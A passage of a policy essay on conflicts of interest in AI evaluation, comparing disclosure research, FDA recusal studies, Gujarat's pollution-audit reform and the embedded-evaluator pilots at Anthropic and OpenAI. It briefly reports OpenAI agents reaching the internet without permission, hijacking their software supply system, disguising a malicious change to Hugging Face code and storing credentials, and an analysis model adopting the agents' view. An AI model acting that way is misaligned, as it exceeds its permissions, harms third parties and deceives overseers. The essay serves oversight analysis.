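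Some readers then exaggerated OpenAI's restrictions on the investigators. The agreed period began on 26 June, not 7 July as one reader complained, although nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first visit proved too short. OpenAI's power to redact the report and to refuse access next time is a serious limitation, but it doesn't justify a third reader's claim that nobody should call the report independent in any sense. The investigators contradicted OpenAI on the motive for the attack and told readers what they had been unable to check, which they would be unlikely to have done if OpenAI had controlled their conclusions.

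The investigators also corrected a mistake of their own. They first thought "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They could read only a small part of the material themselves and left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often adopted the agents' point of view. In one case it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it. Wijk and colleagues warn that they probably missed other errors.

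In these examples, people found the mistakes by checking the transcripts or the published terms. Speculating about anyone's motives would not have revealed that PHASEONE was a name.

### Changes that began inside a lab

OpenAI took its most drastic steps before the outside investigation started. OpenAI says it stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, shut down the workloads it knew were using that family of internal models by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It reached its agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July, so their findings cannot have prompted these steps. The findings may have influenced the wider monitoring that OpenAI promised in August, since OpenAI said that METR and Redwood's work had informed its analysis.

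A different outsider, Hugging Face, did help. It had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own tools raised an alarm on 19 July, but its staff did not at first connect it to the break-in. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI might have taken much longer to understand what had happened if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

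OpenAI's staff had enough information to act earlier. Around 26 May one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the system that supplied their software, and took it offline. Testing resumed two days later, after some repairs. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood why the message board mattered. An outside inspector with the same alerts might also have missed this, but would have had less reason to want testing to resume.

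Employees can also change a lab's behaviour by objecting. Protests by OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back and stop one of Greg Brockman's political gifts, though neither case was mainly about safety. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge also began inside the company. Insiders can change a lab faster than outsiders because they already have access to it, but they may use that influence to loosen safeguards as easily as to tighten them.

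### What gave critics influence

| Case | Documents | Technical access | Press attention | Legal leverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Founding papers, public statements, testimony | None needed | Wide | Two attorneys general could act | Nonprofit kept control; the reported plan to end the profit cap survived |
| Hugging Face attack | Messages and transcripts supplied by OpenAI | Six days, on OpenAI's terms | Wide | None used by the investigators | Better public knowledge; uncertain effect on OpenAI |
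| Anthropic's pledge | Old and new versions of the policy | None | Some | None against rewriting the policy | Pledge stayed dropped |

The clearest difference between the OpenAI campaign and the criticism of Anthropic is legal. OpenAI's founders had written its purpose into legal documents, which state officials could still enforce after its leaders wanted a different structure. Anthropic wrote its own safety policy and was free to rewrite it, even under California's SB 53. Its critics could show that it had abandoned a commitment, but they had no official to take the evidence to.

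Documents helped critics in all three cases by letting them argue from a lab's own words or records, but they were not enough to save Anthropic's pledge. The Hugging Face investigation required technical access, because no public document could have shown what the agents were trying to do. The investigators had that access only because OpenAI agreed, and they could not use it to judge the company's decisions.

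Press attention seems to work best when it reaches people the lab depends on. OpenAI released most former staff from their exit agreements within days of Vox publishing the papers, though no regulator had ordered it to, and Epoch promised fuller disclosure after the dispute over FrontierMath. Those concessions were fairly small. OpenAI gave up a threat it said it had never carried out, and Epoch kept its contract. A binding promise to stop training could cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and bad publicity alone is unlikely to secure one.

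## Which safeguards reduce the bias?

Institutions nearly always start by asking people to disclose their conflicts of interest, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost all policies include disclosure, though they differ in many other ways. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets people keep their shares, friends and jobs. Stricter rules require people to sell their shares, stand aside from a decision or wait before taking a job. Another approach is to change who chooses and pays the person making the judgement. This approach has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence concerns factory pollution, and no AI lab seems to have adopted it in full.

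### Declaring the interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure with jars of coins. One student saw a jar briefly from a distance and was paid more the closer her guess was to its value. Before she guessed, an adviser who had examined the jar closely sent her a suggestion. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average, and those who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20. When advisers in the second group knew that their incentive had been disclosed to the guesser, their average suggestion rose to about $24.

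The guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough to make up for the advisers' extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have raised their figure because they expected the guessers to mark it down. Others may have felt morally licensed to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), studied both mechanisms and again found that disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

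The same thing could happen with AI risk. Suppose a safety researcher who owns shares in her lab would put a model's risk at 3% if she were impartial. If nobody knows about the shares, she tells a legislator 2% and he believes her. If she declares them, she may feel free to say 1%, and he may add half again and settle on 1.5%. He has become more sceptical and less accurate. (These figures are invented.)

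The students were playing a short game with no reputation at stake, which may have made them bolder than a professional would be. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers did have reputations to protect, and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse. They also suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is less reassuring for AI evaluation, where the client is often the lab, because competition rewards honesty only if the client wants an honest answer.

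Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, so the listener can ignore the advice. It is much harder to discount a biased estimate from someone who sincerely believes it, and most people with conflicts of interest in the AI debate are probably sincere.

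Disclosure seems more useful when people can still get rid of the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them when they could, so that they would have nothing to disclose. A disclosure rule could therefore encourage an evaluator to sell her shares in a lab, but it would do little about a conflict that is harder to remove, such as her marriage to someone who works there.

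When a writer declares an interest, readers also know what to check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (November 2026) attacked OpenAI's new programme for outside assessors and ended by disclosing that the magazine's parent organisation had sued the company. Although readers can't tell how much the lawsuit sharpened the article's tone, they can compare its claims with the assessors' own announcements, which confirm, for example, that OpenAI can control which of its staff some assessors speak to.

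### Selling, standing aside and waiting

Selling shares, or divestment, works even if the owner doesn't know whether the shares affected her judgement, and outsiders can verify it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes in its idea of independence a rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating. The rule is easy to defend because an evaluator doesn't need shares in a lab to do her job, though she may well need friends there to understand how it works.

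An American evaluator who sells $5 million of shares that cost her almost nothing could owe $1 million or more in federal tax. Government officials who have to sell can apply for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax if they move the money into permitted assets such as diversified funds. Staff of private evaluators get no such relief, though they will be doing some of the same work. A former lab employee may also be unable to sell for months because of a lock-up, or for years if the company stays private. Until she can sell, the only remedy is to keep her away from decisions about that lab.

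There is some evidence on how much recusal changes decisions. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, studied 221 meetings of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter had disclosed a conflict. Excluding the conflicted voters would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug under review, but it would not have changed the majority's position at any meeting. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) found a bias towards the drug's sponsor among members with ties only to the sponsor, but none among members who also had ties to its competitors.

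Neither study could rule out that conflicted experts voted differently because they knew more. But Pham-Kanter's result is mildly encouraging for evaluators that work with several labs, since they have less reason to favour any one lab. They could still be too lenient with all of them. Lurie's result is less encouraging than it looks, because one or two biased votes may not change a committee's decision. Only a handful of people may decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release, so one person's bias can easily matter more there.

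Recusal is also hard to apply to friendships in a field this small. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants, which would generally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict. That may be true, but if everyone with such ties stood aside, there might be few qualified people left. An evaluator could assign staff with friends at Anthropic to assess OpenAI instead, but because the two companies are rivals, those friendships would give the staff a reason to be harsh.

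METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. This is sensible, but for social ties it mostly means disclosure, which has all the problems found in the coin-jar experiments.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for outside assessors. Making evaluators wait before they join a lab makes sense, given that credit analysts and patent examiners tended to favor their future employers, but a short wait removes only some of the temptation. Someone who hopes to spend four years at a lab can still do so after waiting a year. A longer wait would work better but would also put off recruits. The labs could take on more of this burden by promising not to hire their assessors for some time, and assessors who never meant to apply would lose nothing.

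### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on changing who chooses and pays an evaluator took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system. They took 473 factories, left about half of them under the old rules, and changed several things at once for the others, which they had chosen at random:

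- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

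Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Carelessness is hard to accept as the explanation, because careless auditors would sometimes report too much pollution as well.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and became more truthful only at the factories in the new one, so the reform didn't work only by attracting honest people. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the ordinary variation between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for them.

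This result is more convincing than any of the laboratory studies of bias, because it comes from working professionals reporting on real factories, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. However, the experiment can't show which part of the package reduced the bias, because every factory in the reformed group got all of it. Only pay for accuracy was introduced later than the rest, and comparing the second year with the first gives much weaker evidence than comparing two randomly chosen groups.

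The parts may also have depended on each other. An auditor with no customer to please could still save money by never visiting the factory, but the repeat measurements made that risky. If a fifth of readings are checked at random, an auditor who invents one reading has a 20% chance of being caught, and one who invents ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But repeat measurements might have achieved little if the factories had kept choosing their auditors, because an auditor who was caught could still have been popular with customers. It seems safest to credit the combination, and to be cautious about expecting the same effect from an AI scheme that borrows only one part.

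Duflo and colleagues also studied something easier to measure than AI risk. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions a few weeks later to check whether the first reading was plausible. No instrument measures the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, but a second team can repeat many of the tests behind such an estimate, such as tests of how often a model helps with a cyberattack or tries to disable its monitoring.

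### Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are, and outsiders review them. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and METR, which has done several of the reviews, takes no payment for them. Payment is therefore much less of a problem than it was under Gujarat's old audit system, but Anthropic still chooses its reviewers, which is a bigger problem.

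METR has at least seen a good deal of unpublished material and been able to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR accepted that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second point, particularly two weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

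On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's control was much more visible in this study, because the company could redact any non-public information. According to METR, it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

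Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument is serious, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, as does the company's case for export controls, and Anthropic itself decided which redactions were necessary.

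The study's most quoted finding was that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. That could embarrass a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but investors might well like it. The publication of this finding is therefore weaker evidence of METR's freedom than the disagreement about the threshold.

McCandlish said this study was separate from the embedded evaluators Dario Amodei promised in September 2026, an outside team with lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic. The embedded evaluation began in October. Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models'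 architecture.

The publication terms are better than those for the November study. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. But Anthropic could interpret "narrowly defined" in many ways, and the November redactions give readers a reason to watch how it does.

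Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest, which limits an evaluator to a narrow investigation and requires Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. This may be meant only to build trust gradually, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic during the review.

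Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this in September, before the terms were public, and METR has since got stronger publication rights than the criticism might suggest. But the objection about authority still holds, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily.

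### OpenAI's pilots

Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Several of the assessors have published unusually clear accounts of their restrictions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, due to start in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

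OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The second restriction is a particular problem because the public can already test released models to some extent, so the main reason to send anyone inside is to examine the unreleased ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee, so it can appeal to someone other than the managers whose work it is judging. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governing structure, and its willingness to overrule those managers is untested.

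Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable (reproduced in part in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). This limit is useful, but when an embarrassing finding is closely tied to a genuine secret, a company can usually give the secret as its reason for a redaction.

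The rules about conversations with employees are stricter. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

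This could prevent accidental leaks, but it could also discourage the employees with the most to say. Suppose an engineer thinks her team hid a bad test result. If she has to reveal herself to the company before she can describe it to an assessor, she may keep quiet, and the assessor won't know what to ask for. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

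METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to give. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessment's scope is narrower than the one METR has proposed for such assessments.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, develops tools for understanding what happens inside models. It will publish some findings, but it will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that has recently discussed a takeover has an obvious secondary interest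 in the buyer's opinion of it. It would be more accurate to call Goodfire an engineering partner than an assessor.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the partners credible, but he finds that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right. The assessors' openness about the restrictions is also valuable, because readers can at least see which questions went unasked. But, as is usual with disclosure, someone who learns that OpenAI blocked part of an investigation still has to guess what the missing part contained.

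The table sets the main arrangements beside the reformed system in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the judge | Who pays | What the judge can publish | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random draw | Central pool | Reports went to the regulator | Two-year experiment, completed |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | METR's donors | Its conclusions; Anthropic could redact non-public information | Several published |
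| METR embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Findings without a veto; narrow redactions | Began in October 2026 |
| Apollo embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI | Apollo normally charges labs | Two reports; redactions; limits on employees' statements | Four-month pilot, announced in November 2026 |
| Transluce embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the individuals | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | Results on released models only; redactions | Six-week pilot, due to start in December 2026 |

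The labs have made more progress on how outside examiners are paid than on who chooses them. A lab can still decide who examines it, what they see and whether they are invited back. None of the arrangements in the table includes random repeat checks, which may have accounted for much of the improvement in Gujarat, although labs could introduce these more easily than they could give up control of access.

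### Who could take the choice away from the labs

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported, so it cannot stop a company from choosing an auditor it likes or replacing one it doesn't. OpenAI presented its pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. A vague public commitment can therefore be worse than none if it gives a company an easier standard to meet.

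Legislators could go further by regulating the certifiers and auditors themselves. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. State approval alone would not stop developers from choosing their own certifier. If several were available, a developer would have a reason to pick the most lenient, and a certifier that wanted business would have a reason to become lenient. Another Californian proposal, AB 1405, would have AI auditors register with the state and create a way to report their misconduct. Registration could remove the worst auditors, but it would not protect good ones from losing customers.

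AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, focuses on how thorough audits should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), its paper, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the short, limited assessments outsiders already do, and the highest is meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers tell a six-week pilot from a real inspection, since companies describe both as independent assessment. Who appoints the auditor matters even more at the higher levels, because the easiest way for a lab to deceive an auditor would be to choose a gullible one.

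The Gujarat reform also depended on a regulator that could punish factories once it knew the truth. AI evaluators mostly report to the public and the company instead. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that Attorney General Rob Bonta claimed the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI did not choose Bonta and cannot end his access by declining to renew a pilot. But a lawsuit normally comes after the damage, and the state's lawyers will need technical help from the same small group of experts.

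A closer copy of the Gujarat system would charge every frontier lab a compulsory fee and let a public body use the money to hire evaluators. The body could draw them at random from a list of qualified organisations. Labs would need some right to object to evaluators on security grounds, preferably before the draw, so that they could not use it to remove whoever had been picked. With only a few capable organisations, the same ones would keep coming up and might still become friendly with the labs. But they would have less reason to fear for their income, since a lab they had criticised could not cut it off.

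Labs could adopt part of this without a law. Anthropic and OpenAI could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign the evaluators, and have a second organisation repeat a random fifth of the tests. They would probably object, correctly, that sharing unreleased models with more people increases the risk of leaks. But evaluators could do much of the checking on the labs' own premises and equipment, where METR's staff already work.
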